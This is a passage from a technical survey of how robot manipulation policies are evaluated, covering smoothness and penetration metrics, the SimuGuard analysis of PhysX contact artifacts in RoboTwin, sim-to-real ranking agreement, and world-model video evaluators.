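Their measure of smoothness is jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. If $x_t$ is the position of the hand at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, the average jerk over a rollout of $T$ steps is

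$$\text{jerk}=\frac{1}{(T-3)\,\Delta t^3}\sum_{t=1}^{T-3}\big\|(x_{t+3}-x_t)-3\,(x_{t+2}-x_{t+1})\big\|$$

A hand that moves through 0, 1, 2 and 3 mm in successive steps has zero jerk. If the last position is 4 mm instead, the expression between the double bars is 1 mm, which gives a jerk of 8 m/s³ at 20 steps per second. At 50 steps per second, the same 1 mm gives 125 m/s³, so jerk values are comparable only at the same sampling rate.

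Path length adds up the distances between successive positions:

$$\text{path length}=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|$$

Wang and colleagues compute both measures for the joint angles as well. They also count slips, in which a grasped object unintentionally loses contact with the gripper, and the robot's collisions with itself or its surroundings.

As with violation rates, a robot that never moves gets a perfect score of zero on all of these measures. In the cube handover task, GR00T N1.6 had no slips, the best result of any policy. It completed only 1% of the task's stages on average, so it probably almost never held the cube.

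### Similar success, different motion

The table compares ACT and π0.5 on three tasks. Collisions and slips are averages per rollout. The human figures come only from successful demonstrations.

| Task | Operator | Success rate | Jerk (m/s³) | Self-collisions | Other collisions | Slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack a box | ACT | 48% | 6.8 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Pack a box | π0.5 | 54% | 27.6 | 1.24 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
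| Pack a box | Human | 100% | 28.2 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Lift a pot | ACT | 44% | 15.7 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Lift a pot | π0.5 | 52% | 27.7 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Lift a pot | Human | 100% | 62.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand over a cube | ACT | 8% | 4.5 | 6.28 | 1.72 | 0.28 |
| Hand over a cube | π0.5 | 40% | 18.1 | 2.30 | 1.32 | 0.26 |

π0.5 and ACT succeeded about equally often at packing a box, but π0.5 had four times the jerk and a path 2.7 times as long (4.6 m against 1.7 m). Wang and colleagues conclude that success rates don't capture real differences in how policies move.

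The averages include failed rollouts, though, in which a robot may wander until time runs out, so we can't tell how much the successful motions differed. ACT also moved more slowly, covering about 2.7 mm per step compared with 8.1 mm for π0.5. This may explain some of its smoothness, because following the same path at half the speed produces only an eighth of the jerk.

Smooth motion was not reliably safer. ACT had the lowest jerk on all eight tasks, but in the cube handover it collided with itself almost three times as often as π0.5. Part of the difference came from ACT's longer rollouts, but it still had 1.8 times as many self-collisions per step. When lifting a pot, the human operators had the highest jerk but no collisions or slips. The jerk formula uses only the hand's position, so an arm that sweeps a glass off the table in one smooth movement still gets an excellent score.

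Some of the metrics largely duplicate each other. The rank correlation between the two jerk measures is 0.96, and the path-length measures correlate at 0.95 or more. Completion time correlates with success at about −0.6, partly by construction, because successful rollouts end early and failed ones can run to the 1,000-step limit.

The most successful policy on a task also scored best on the other metrics in only 34 of 104 comparisons. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that success is a poor proxy for overall quality. But with six policies, the most successful one would have scored best in only about 17 comparisons by chance.

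### Joint, speed and torque limits

Feasibility depends on the limits of a particular robot. For every joint $j$ and at every moment $t$, the joint angle $q_j$, its speed $\dot q_j$ and the motor torque $\tau_j$ have to stay within the range that the hardware allows:

$$q_j^{\min}\le q_j(t)\le q_j^{\max}\qquad |\dot q_j(t)|\le v_j^{\max}\qquad |\tau_j(t)|\le \tau_j^{\max}$$

The angle limits determine which poses the arm can reach, and the speed limits determine how fast it can move between them. Torque is harder to judge from a video because the motors must accelerate the arm, support its weight and the load, and supply any force the hand applies when it pushes on something.

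Suppose a wrist joint with a limit of 12 N·m holds a 2 kg pan whose centre is 40 cm away horizontally. Ignoring the weight of the hand, keeping the pan still takes 2 × 9.81 × 0.4, or 7.8 N·m. Lifting it with an upward acceleration of 6 m/s² takes 2 × 15.81 × 0.4, or 12.6 N·m, which is more than the joint can supply. If that acceleration is constant, the jerk is zero, so the smoothness score would be perfect even though the robot can't perform the motion.

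An average also hides short peaks. A joint that exceeds its speed limit for a tenth of a second can make a motion infeasible, but it barely changes the average jerk of a long rollout. RoboEval has no metric that compares the motion with such limits, and the 87 N·m rule in SafeVLA-Bench covers only torque.

A benchmark could instead report the highest percentage of any limit that the robot reached, using the limits in the real arm's data sheet. If the simulator already enforces accurate limits, the recorded motion can't exceed them, and the success rate reflects them without a separate metric.

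### FRAME in simulation and on a real arm

Wagh and Rudrasamudram (2026), in *FRAME*, offer a software library of more than 15 metrics that developers can compute during training or afterwards. Its smoothness measure for a path with $L$ positions $p_i$ is

$$PS=\frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{i=1}^{L-2}\|p_{i+2}-2p_{i+1}+p_i\|$$

This metric reflects acceleration rather than jerk, and lower values mean smoother motion. The formula does not divide by the time step, so the result again depends on the sampling rate.

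The experiments covered four policies on PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. They also covered two policies on an SO-101, the low-cost arm from the SafeVLA-Bench pilot, which had to pick up an object and put it in a bin.

| Setting | Policy | Success rate | Path length | Smoothness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | Diffusion Policy, keypoints | 74.0% | 1,647 pixels | 2.38 |
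| PushT | Diffusion Policy, images | 66.0% | 1,834 pixels | 2.34 |
| PushT | VQ-BeT | 63.7% | 1,740 pixels | 2.90 |
| PushT | ACT | 34.0% | 2,105 pixels | 2.84 |
| Real SO-101 | SmolVLA | 50% | 2,517 mm | 0.592 |
| Real SO-101 | π0 | 0% | 2,903 mm | 0.580 |

On PushT, the image-based Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT had similar success rates but clearly different smoothness. VQ-BeT and ACT were about equally smooth, but VQ-BeT succeeded almost twice as often. Smoothness therefore adds information beyond the success rate, but it predicts success poorly.

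The result on the real arm is similar. SmolVLA succeeded in half of its attempts and π0 in none, though their motions were almost equally smooth. Wagh and Rudrasamudram suggest that π0 starts the right motion but then fails to grasp precisely enough. They also say that failed attempts were often hesitant or shaky near the object, but the averages don't show this. They recorded only ten episodes and treat the result as a qualitative observation. With ten attempts per policy, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate would run from 24% to 76% for SmolVLA and from 0% to 28% for π0.

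In another test, the smoothness value of an ACT policy fell from 0.35 to 0.24 during training while its success rate stayed at 2% or below. Wagh and Rudrasamudram interpret this as progress that the success rate doesn't capture, but the policy may only have learned to move more smoothly while still failing. The ready-made ACT policy in the table had a value of 2.84 on the same task, about twelve times as high as 0.24, with almost the same path length. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which seems likely to come from a difference in sampling or scaling.

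The library can also compute collision rate, closest distance to an obstacle and average closeness to obstacles. Wagh and Rudrasamudram report none of these because their set-ups had no contact or proximity signals, and they leave them to "future hardware-instrumented experiments". They describe smooth motion as critical for safe operation, but their experiments don't test this. In their comparison of frameworks, they list FRAME as having safety metrics and RoboEval as having none, although only RoboEval has published collision counts.

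### A hand inside an object

Penetration depth matters most for dexterous hands, which have several fingers and can turn an object without putting it down. Such a hand touches an object in many places at once. Simulators compute contacts approximately, so a simulated finger can end up partly inside the object. A real finger would stop at the surface or push the object away.

Researchers use four main measures:

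- **Maximum penetration depth:** how far the deepest point of the hand lies beneath the object's surface. *OpenDexGrasp* (2026) computes it from the corner points of the hand's surface mesh.
- **Mean penetration depth:** the average depth over the points of the hand, or over those that penetrate.
- **Intersection volume:** the volume that the hand and the object both occupy.
- **Simulation displacement:** how far the object moves when a simulated hand holds it against gravity. *PartDexTOG* (2025) tracks the object's centre of mass.

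Penetration depth and intersection volume can rank contacts differently. A palm that sinks 1 mm into a box over an area of 20 cm² has an intersection volume of 2 cm³. A fingertip that sinks in 10 mm over 0.5 cm² is ten times as deep but has an intersection volume of only 0.5 cm³.

The mean penetration depth depends heavily on which points are included. Suppose a script checks 1,000 points on a hand and finds one that is 4 mm deep and nine that are 2 mm deep. The mean is 2.2 mm over the penetrating points and 0.022 mm over all 1,000 points.

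There is no settled limit for acceptable depth either. One success test in *DextER* (2026) allows a depth of at most 1 mm. But *DexterCap* (2026) recorded human hands handling objects and found an average overlap of 3.8 mm between the reconstructed hand and the object, which it attributes to soft flesh giving way. Such grasps would fail a 1 mm limit even though people performed them. A rigid metal finger doesn't give way, so the right limit depends on what the robot's hand is made of.

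### A depth of zero by construction

*D-Grasp* (Christen, Kocabas and colleagues, 2021) trained a simulated human hand to grasp and move objects, starting from a single example pose for each grasp. To save computing time, the simulator used simplified shapes, such as a cylinder for a soup can. The hand did not overlap the objects at all in the simulator, but the average overlap measured on the detailed shapes was between 1.7 and 3.4 cm³.

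Abuelsamen (2026) argues in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 methods, that neither figure shows how deep the hand sank into the object in the simulation used to train the policy. The first is zero by construction, because the simulator keeps the simplified shapes apart whatever the policy does. The second describes shapes that the simulator never used, but it is still a useful warning about feasibility, since a real hand would meet the real surface before reaching the recorded pose.

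Overlap can also make a grasp look better than it is. Abuelsamen cites an observation in the appendix of *D-Grasp* that an object can get caught inside the hand's mesh and then can't fall. The results for *D-Grasp*'s comparison methods fit this explanation. Recorded human grasps succeeded 35% of the time with an overlap of 4.4 cm³, and an adjusted version of them succeeded 50% of the time with 9.7 cm³. Grasps estimated from images reached 60% with 14.0 cm³, although those came from another dataset and had better contact to begin with. Success doesn't require large overlap, however, since the trained policy had the highest success rates and the smallest overlap volumes.

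Only 12% of the papers that Abuelsamen could classify report any measure of physically plausible contact. None reports penetration depth for its own policy's rollouts in the simulator where the policy ran. To check for missed measurements, Abuelsamen reread 25 of the 85 papers recorded as not addressing penetration and found none. At 95% confidence, at most eight of the 85 contain one. The original search missed *D-Grasp*, the survey's clearest example, so it may have missed other relevant papers.

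Even a depth taken directly from the simulator depends on the simulator's settings. Many engines treat contact like a stiff spring, so the depth is the force divided by the stiffness. A fingertip that presses with 10 N against a stiffness of 10,000 N/m sinks in by 1 mm. With ten times the stiffness, the same policy produces a depth of 0.1 mm.

Results can depend heavily on the simulator. In an example from Abuelsamen, a set of two-handed grasps from the BimanGrasp method succeeded 54% of the time in one simulator. In another, with lower friction, the same grasps succeeded half as often and penetrated the objects by more than a centimetre.

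### Judging a policy by what it was trained on

A developer who sees deep penetration may add a penalty for it to the training reward. Abuelsamen argues that the developer can then no longer use depth to evaluate the policy, because the policy learns to reduce the measured depth, which may not improve the grasp. For example, a policy penalised for depth at certain points on the fingers could let other parts of the hand sink into the object.

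The survey uses PhysHOI as an example of the general problem. This method rewards a simulated human figure for copying a recorded motion with an object. Any contact pushed the object off its recorded path, so the figure could get the highest reward by never touching it. Abuelsamen proposes evaluating policies with a measure not used to train them.

The rule also applies to smoothness. Wang and colleagues and Wagh and Rudrasamudram both suggest using their metrics as training signals. Low jerk would then no longer be independent evidence of good motion. The real-arm trials in OopsieVerse avoided this problem because people judged safety by what they saw, not by the damage model used in training.

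Taken literally, the rule would also disqualify the success rate whenever a policy learns from a reward for success. A more practical version would let researchers report the quantity they trained on if they also report an independent measure.

### A reporting protocol

Abuelsamen proposes measuring penetration in at least 100 simulated rollouts per policy, with code that plays no part in the reward or in the decision to end a rollout. A paper would then report:

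- the maximum and mean depth in each rollout, with an interval that shows how much they vary between rollouts
- the share of frames in which the depth exceeds 2 mm
- how densely the script samples the hand's surface
- the simulator's settings for separating overlapping bodies
- at least one rendered rollout that readers can inspect.

These requirements deal with most of the problems above. Readers could tell whether a low penetration depth came from the policy or the settings, and a video would show a finger inside a jar even if the sampling missed it. The 2 mm threshold is less well founded, since Abuelsamen borrowed it from an earlier method and describes it as a convention, not a physical limit.

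The full protocol also covers success, robustness, unseen objects and transfer to real robots. To measure success, it requires 100 real rollouts per policy and task, enough to estimate a rate to within about ten percentage points. Researchers who only want to compare two policies can instead run both from the same 57 starting conditions on each task. If they also run 100 trials per policy and task on unseen objects, comparing two policies on three tasks would take 942 real rollouts, or about 16 hours at one minute each. Nobody has run the protocol yet. Many of the surveyed papers base a reported success rate on only ten real trials.

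### Evidence from real robots

Neither RoboEval nor FRAME reports a correlation between motion quality and success or safety on a physical robot. RoboEval is a simulation study, and FRAME leaves such an analysis to future work. The ten episodes on the SO-101 give no reason to expect a strong link between motion quality and success, and they contain no safety data. For now, jerk and path length are useful for describing how a policy moves and diagnosing why it fails, but they can't replace a check for collisions or force.

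Penetration depth has a similar limitation. The BimanGrasp paper calls penetration the main cause of failed grasps, but it counts any grasp with more than 1.5 mm of total penetration as a failure. The finding therefore shows how often grasps exceeded that limit in simulation, not whether they would fail on a real hand.

Abuelsamen also gives an example of a large gap between simulation and reality. In AutoEval, a system for testing robots automatically, one policy succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts and 47 of 50 real attempts at the same task. Some evidence suggests that better physics helps. In another study that the survey cites, researchers adjusted a simulated hand to match a real one and then trained policies in it. The version whose motion matched best led to 8 successful real grasps out of 10, and the worst match led to none.

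The proposed protocol could test penetration depth in the same way, because it pairs 100 real rollouts with 100 simulated ones from matching starting conditions. Researchers could check whether the real hand drops the object from the same starts that produce deep penetration in simulation. If depth had no relation to real failures, the correlation across 100 pairs would be within about 0.2 of zero.

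## Failures caused by the simulator: SimuGuard

A physics engine can throw a correctly placed can out of its basket, and the benchmark then scores a failure. In one such rollout, the can drifts at 0.2 m/s after the robot lets go. One physics step (4 milliseconds) later, it is moving at 22 m/s, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can would have to fall about 25 metres to reach that speed under gravity.

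Zhou and colleagues found this rollout in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. The policy was LingBot-VA, which predicts future video together with its actions. Zhou and colleagues call the event a contact artifact: an object starts to move at a contact, but neither the robot's contact nor gravity accounts for the motion. Their tool, SimuGuard, searches for contact artifacts and tests whether they changed the outcome. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained a contact artifact.

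### How engines separate overlapping bodies

Simulated bodies can overlap because the engine moves them in small jumps. A can travelling at 1 m/s covers 4 mm in one step and may end up with its edge inside the basket wall. The engine then has to push the two apart.

PhysX, the engine behind RoboTwin, tries to remove the whole overlap within one step. This requires a speed of roughly the overlap's depth divided by the step's duration. In the artifacts on the can task, the median overlap was 21.5 mm, and removing it in 4 ms requires 5.4 m/s. The can's measured speed changed by 4.36 m/s. MuJoCo, the engine behind LIBERO and RoboCasa, models contact as softer and spreads the correction over several steps, so the same overlap produces a much slower push.

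To compare the engines, Zhou and colleagues placed the can in its basket in 300 overlapping or nearly overlapping positions, with no robot present. PhysX threw the can out of the basket in 91% of these positions and MuJoCo in 5%. Much of the difference comes from settings. MuJoCo threw the can out in 42% of positions when they shortened the time over which it corrects an overlap from 20 to 8 ms, and PhysX never threw it out once they limited the speed at which it separates bodies to 0.1 m/s. Even with RoboTwin's settings, PhysX gently resolved overlaps shallower than 10 mm.

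Game developers have long known about such explosions. O3DE's *PhysX Best Practices*, a guide for an open-source game engine, warns that an object intersecting the terrain "might rocket into space". In RoboTwin, the can and the basket were mostly not touching, whereas the usual explanation is that someone placed two objects so that they overlapped.

### An overlap that did not exist

Physics engines split complicated objects into convex pieces, which have no hollows, because distances between them are easier to compute. RoboTwin's can has 22 pieces and its basket has 54. In the 35 rollouts that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two pieces that supposedly overlapped were a median of 15 mm apart when the step began, and the can moved less than 1 mm during the step.

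PhysX finds the closest points of two pieces with a standard algorithm called GJK, which builds small triangles and refines them until the distance stops shrinking. A triangle whose corners lie almost on a line causes rounding errors, so the engine discards it. For a triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$, PhysX 5.3.1 does this when

$$|ab\times ac|^2\le 2^{-23}$$

with lengths in metres. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so the test also discards triangles that are well shaped but small. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm is small enough, and the pieces of a thin basket wall produce triangles of about that size.

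Without the triangle, the search stops early and returns the wrong closest points. PhysX may then measure from the far side of a piece, which turns a gap into an overlap as deep as the gap plus the thickness of the piece. In the rollout with the flying can, two pieces 21 mm apart had a reported overlap of 27.5 mm. (A penetration depth taken from this contact data, like those proposed for robot hands, would be just as wrong.)

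NVIDIA had already lowered the threshold to $2^{-46}$ in PhysX 5.4.0. At that threshold, PhysX discards an isosceles right triangle only if its equal sides are shorter than about 0.35 mm. But SAPIEN, the simulator that RoboTwin uses, still includes version 5.3.1. Zhou and colleagues ran the collision code outside the simulator on the recorded positions from 20 false contacts. All 20 reappeared with the old threshold and none with the new one, while four real overlaps kept their depth. Since they changed only the threshold, this is convincing evidence that it caused the false contacts.

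### From recording to rerun

SimuGuard runs inside a benchmark's evaluation script. At every physics step, it records the motor commands, the position and velocity of each body, and all contacts. Recording slows the evaluation but doesn't disturb it. In one check, 59 tracked objects moved identically with and without recording.

The detector first checks for sudden motion. An object becomes a candidate if it touched something within the last 40 ms, moves faster than 0.5 m/s, and changed its velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step. Within 240 ms, it must also travel 4 cm and either fly free or collide violently with its container.

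The next stage removes ordinary falls. It keeps an event only if the object's top speed was more than 1.5 times $\sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}$, the speed of free fall from a height $\Delta z$. A bottle that drops 20 cm into a bin reaches about 2 m/s, so the detector would keep the event only if the bottle moved faster than about 3 m/s. On 60 rollouts labelled by people, this stage raised the number on which the detector agreed with the labels from 39 to 58.

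The last stage filters out motion that the robot causes indirectly by moving another object. If the robot's base pushes a basket across the floor, the bread inside moves too, although the robot never touches it. The detector therefore discards an event if the object moved less than 1.5 times as fast as whatever was carrying it.

SimuGuard tests whether an artifact determined the outcome by replaying the rollout from its starting state with the recorded motor commands. PhysX can't exactly restore a saved state when bodies are touching, so each replay has to begin at the first step. An unmodified replay matches the recording bit for bit, so if someone changes one setting partway through, any difference in the outcome must come from that change.

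The table shows replays of the can task in which Zhou and colleagues changed one setting 0.1 seconds before the first artifact. The speeds are medians over all 37 rollouts with an artifact, 21 of which had failed.

| Change | Failures that then passed | Top speed of the can |
|---|---|---|
| Contact offset of 1 mm instead of 10 mm | 19 of 21 | 0.91 m/s |
| Separation speed of at most 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
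| Can ten times as heavy | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |

The contact offset is the distance at which the engine starts to prepare for a collision. For contact problems, NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Collision*, part of the PhysX documentation, recommends a larger offset, heavier objects, and a lower separation speed. Here a smaller offset worked best because it made the engine ignore pieces that weren't close to each other.

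In the last row, more solver iterations turned 12 failures into successes, even though the can still shot off at 11 m/s. Any small change can alter where a flying can lands, so a successful replay doesn't prove that the change removed the error. A drop in the can's speed is better evidence.

### Four scores for LingBot-VA

On the five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of 260 rollouts. The detector flagged 59 rollouts, including 19 successes. If removing ejections could change the outcomes of only the flagged rollouts, the success rate without ejections would be between 75.8% (if all 59 failed) and 98.5% (if all 59 succeeded). Zhou and colleagues compute four scores within this range, each requiring a further assumption.

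| Score | Calculation | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 216 / 260 | 83.1% | Every ejection is the policy's fault |
| Replay | (216 + 21 − 10) / 260 | 87.3% | The policy would have acted the same way without the ejection |
| Exclusion | (216 − 19) / (260 − 59) | 98.0% | Flagged rollouts are as hard as the others |
| New rollouts with a speed limit | 148 / 170 | 87.1% | The limit changes nothing that the task needs |

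During the replay used for the replay score, the engine can push the ejected object away at no more than 1 m/s, from 0.1 seconds before the first artifact to 0.2 seconds after it. With this limit, 21 of the 40 flagged failures succeeded, and 10 of the 19 flagged successes failed. The same limit changed no outcomes in 133 rollouts without an artifact, so it has little effect on its own.

Zhou and colleagues prefer this score because it keeps the recorded actions and changes very little. But it is probably too low, because the can rollouts with an artifact averaged about four flagged events each, and the brief limit covers only the time around the first. When the limit applied to every object until the end of the rollout, the score rose to 91.9%.

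In the new rollouts, the limit stayed on throughout and the policy could react to it. Overall success rose from 81.8% to 87.1% on the same starting states, but success at placing an object in a basket fell from 90% to 50%. The limit evidently interferes with ordinary handling, which contradicts the assumption behind this score.

### One number changed

A better test is to repair the engine and run the policy again. With the smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new rollouts on the five tasks, compared with 89 in the released version, and rollouts with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. The increase in success could be partly chance. Of the 83 starting states scored in both versions, eight led to success only in the repaired engine and two only in the released one. The evidence from a second policy, HyVLA, is firmer because Zhou and colleagues ran it more often. Its successes rose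 from 269 to 290 out of 300, and its rollouts with an artifact fell from 40 to 1. On 39 other tasks, the repair made almost no difference to LingBot-VA, which succeeded in 719 of 780 rollouts, compared with 721.

Of the four scores, the exclusion score came closest to the result from the repaired engine. Exclusion gave 98.0% for LingBot-VA and 95.6% for HyVLA, compared with 98% and 96.7% on the repaired engine. The replay scores of 87.3% and 91.0% were further off. The mix of tasks differs a little between these figures, but not enough to explain the gap for LingBot-VA.

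Excluding ejections can still understate a weaker policy's success rate. Suppose a policy places the can correctly in 50 of 100 rollouts and the engine ejects half of those cans. The reported success rate is 25%. Excluding the 25 ejections raises it to 25/75, or 33%, but the policy placed the can correctly in 50% of rollouts. Ejections happen mostly to objects that the robot has already placed, so excluding them removes mostly correct placements. The error is small for LingBot-VA because it almost always places the can correctly.

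### Demonstrations that fail the same way

Before scoring a policy, RoboTwin runs a scripted demonstration that uses the exact position of every object. If the script fails, RoboTwin skips that starting state. On the can task, the script failed on 22 starting states. The can was ejected in 16 of these, and 13 of the 16 passed when replayed with the limit.

A program with perfect information therefore fails for the same reason as the learned policies, which is good evidence that poor control isn't the cause. The engine error also affects which starting states count in the evaluation. If some layouts make ejections more likely, skipping them hides part of the problem and makes the policies' reported scores higher than they would be on all layouts.

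### A different winner

Zhou and colleagues also compared five models in both versions of the engine and on a real two-armed robot. They ran each model for 20 rollouts on each container task in simulation, and for 10 rollouts on each of three similar tasks on the real robot.

| Model | Released engine | Repaired engine | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 24 of 30 |
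| InternVLA-A1 | 86 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 23 of 30 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 21 of 30 |
| HyVLA | 90 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 20 of 30 |
| StarVLA | 60 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 10 of 30 |

HyVLA ranks first in the released engine but fourth on the real robot. The repaired engine's ranking matches the real one except for a tie at the top, and the rank correlation with the real robot rises from 0.40 to 0.97. That increase depends on gaps of a single rollout. HyVLA's larger sample of 290 successes in 300 would put it ahead of LingBot-VLA, and the correlation would fall to 0.87. The top four on the real robot are also too close for 30 trials each to separate them. The results show that an engine error can change which model ranks first in a benchmark, but they are weaker evidence that the repaired order is correct.

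### Other benchmarks and other errors

Zhou and colleagues audited four more benchmarks. The corrected rates leave out rollouts with a real artifact. For RoboLab and RoboDojo, these rates use the results of a human review.

| Benchmark | Engine | Policy | Rollouts | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, all tasks | PhysX | LingBot-VA | 2,060 | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| RoboDojo, four tasks | PhysX | XR-1 | 40 | 40.0% | 48.5% |
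| RoboLab | PhysX | π0.5 | 2,400 | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| RoboLab | PhysX | GR00T N1.7 | 2,400 | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| LIBERO | MuJoCo | π0.5 | 400 | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| RoboCasa | MuJoCo | XR-1 | 300 | 61.7% | 62.7% |

The two MuJoCo benchmarks had only seven artifacts between them, none faster than 1.6 m/s. On RoboLab, by contrast, the corrections were small because an ejection lowers the score only if the policy would otherwise have succeeded, and GR00T rarely would have. If policies improve, the same engine error could lower their scores more.

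In one of the LIBERO artifacts, MuJoCo computed a force of 412 N between a mug and a part of a microwave that the mug was barely touching. SafeVLA-Bench, which takes simulated forces as given, assigns its maximum severity at 400 N.

In 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting states, objects begin up to 37.7 mm inside the floor or the table. MuJoCo pushes them out and they hop into the air, but they come to rest before the policy acts. π0.5 did no worse from these states (96.2%) than from the others (94.8%).

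The objects that stuck to an open gripper came from RoboLab. One recording shows a power drill hanging from a single finger. A separate rule flags a rollout if, half a second after the gripper opens, the object touches only the fingers and then travels at least 10 cm with them. This rule flagged 179 of 4,800 rollouts. Zhou and colleagues checked 20 of those by eye, and half showed an object that stuck to the gripper or passed through it.

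Updating PhysX won't remove all these errors. RoboDojo runs PhysX on a graphics card, where different code also produces false contacts at thin walls, and nobody has yet traced their cause. Real overlaps can also still launch objects at high speed. In a test with no robot, a heavy cube landed on a light one, sank 32 mm into it and threw it out at 63 m/s, and the smaller threshold made no difference.

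### How far to trust the detector

Five robotics engineers watched 60 short clips of the can task without knowing which ones the detector had flagged. They judged the motion physically implausible in 37 of the 40 flagged clips and in none of the other 20, which Zhou and colleagues had chosen to be difficult. They also judged that the robot had been acting sensibly before the flagged event in 38 of those 40 clips.

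The detector did much worse on new benchmarks. Only 26% of its flags on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo marked real artifacts. Many of the false alarms came from a shelf rack sliding across a table or from objects settling at the start of a rollout. In 200 unflagged rollouts, the detector missed only one error.

A person therefore has to check the flags before using them to change a score. Removing every flagged RoboLab rollout would raise π0.5's success rate to 29.9%, compared with 28.5% after review. This review is less reliable than the one on the can task because a single author watched all 400 clips from the two benchmarks.

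The three stages also add little over a rule based on top speed alone. On RoboLab, SimuGuard had a precision of 26%, compared with 20% for a speed rule that flagged the same number of rollouts. A speed rule tuned on the reviewed clips did slightly better than SimuGuard overall. The tool's exact replay and record of every step are more valuable, because they let users find out why an object moved.

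### Do simulator rankings hold on real robots?

A repaired engine can still rank policies wrongly if the images or the robot's movements differ too much from reality. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test of this in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They built their benchmark, SimplerEnv, by pasting photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and adjusting the simulated joints until the arm followed recorded real movements.

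They measured agreement in two ways. Pearson correlation is close to 1 when simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. Their own measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), counts pairs of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order and weights each by how far apart the two really are. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$ and $R_{\mathcal S,i}$ the simulated one, then

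$$\text{violation}(i,j)=|R_i-R_j|\ \text{ if the simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\ \text{violation}(i,j)$$

An MMRV of 0 means the simulator ordered every pair correctly. For the five models above, MMRV is 0.08 with the released RoboTwin engine and 0.007 with the repaired one. Even the released engine does fairly well, because the models it misordered differed by at most 13 percentage points on the real robot.

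On three groups of tasks with one of its two simulated robots, SimplerEnv reached an average correlation of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056. The usual shortcut, ranking the same policies by how well they predicted recorded human actions, gave a much worse MMRV of 0.375. But the six policies included one from the very start of training and one from 15% of the way through, and policies are easier to rank when some are barely trained.

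Li and colleagues also conclude that the choice of simulator isn't critical for such tasks, because Isaac Sim gave results similar to SAPIEN's. But both simulators use PhysX, so the comparison couldn't reveal an error they share. The tasks also didn't require very accurate simulation, since they mostly involved picking up rigid objects, moving them and opening drawers.

Later results are less uniform. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real arm, using five recent policies and nine tabletop tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for SimplerEnv, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM, a newer simulator. Brief training in REALM raised its correlation to 0.88. The order of the simulators is uncertain, because swapping two adjacent policies in a ranking of five changes the correlation by at least 0.1,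 and each real condition had only five rollouts per task. SimplerEnv's low correlation still suggests that its earlier result doesn't carry over to newer policies.

Simulated and real results agree best on simple tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated picking task and 752 real picking trials, but much less certain results for opening and closing things. *X2Real* (2026) also reports 0.96 for general manipulation, but only 0.84 when three precision tasks are included. In one of these, the legs of a pair of glasses could fold after a failed placement, and the policy couldn't recover. A policy can also behave differently in simulation even when its success rates are similar. On another task, a policy succeeded in 100% of real and 80% of simulated rollouts, but it placed a spoon on the first try on the real robot and needed several attempts in the simulator.

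Some checks cover very few policies. *DREAM* (2026) reproduced the real-world ranking of policies on both of its tasks, but it compared only three kinds of policy. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked three policies on a single task, because its scenes are difficult to rebuild in a real laboratory.

Several of these simulators also underestimate success. In *DREAM*, simulated rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones. In *GSWorld* (2025), π0 averaged 43.5% in simulation and 55% on the real robot. Contact errors and differences in the images could each explain part of this gap, and neither comparison separates the two. Underestimation can change the ranking when it affects some policies more than others. In RoboTwin, the repair added 9 successes for LingBot-VA and 13 for LingBot-VLA but only 4 for HyVLA, which lost first place as a result.

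## Physical errors in generated videos of robots: RoboProbe

A physics simulator needs a digital model of every object in the scene, which people have to build and adjust until it behaves like the real object. A world model doesn't need these object models, because it starts from an image of the scene and generates a video predicting what the robot's cameras would show if the robot carried out the policy's commands. It has no physics engine, so it can't make the contact errors that SimuGuard detects, but its video can show a cup rising before the gripper touches it.

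*RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents five automatic checks for physical errors in generated videos of robots. In tests on videos from five generators, the share of videos that showed an object moving without plausible contact ranged from 20% to 81%, depending on the generator.

### A simulator made of video

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes an evaluation loop in which a world model replaces the simulator. The world model generates the next images from each of the policy's actions and feeds them back to the policy until the rollout ends. A person or a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

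Suppose a policy closes its gripper 2 cm short of a cup. On a real robot, the cup stays on the table, but in the generated video it may rise with the gripper, and the judge records a success. In another video, the robot may push a block through the solid wall of a bin, so that the block ends up inside. The judge may also record a false failure, for example if the cup vanishes on its way to the shelf.

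The judge may not penalize any of this. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) told their vision-language judges to ignore visual artifacts unless these prevented them from assessing the outcome, and not to assess whether the robot carried out the task properly. A block inside the bin then counts as a success however it got there, as it would in a scripted success check.

### Agreement with real robots

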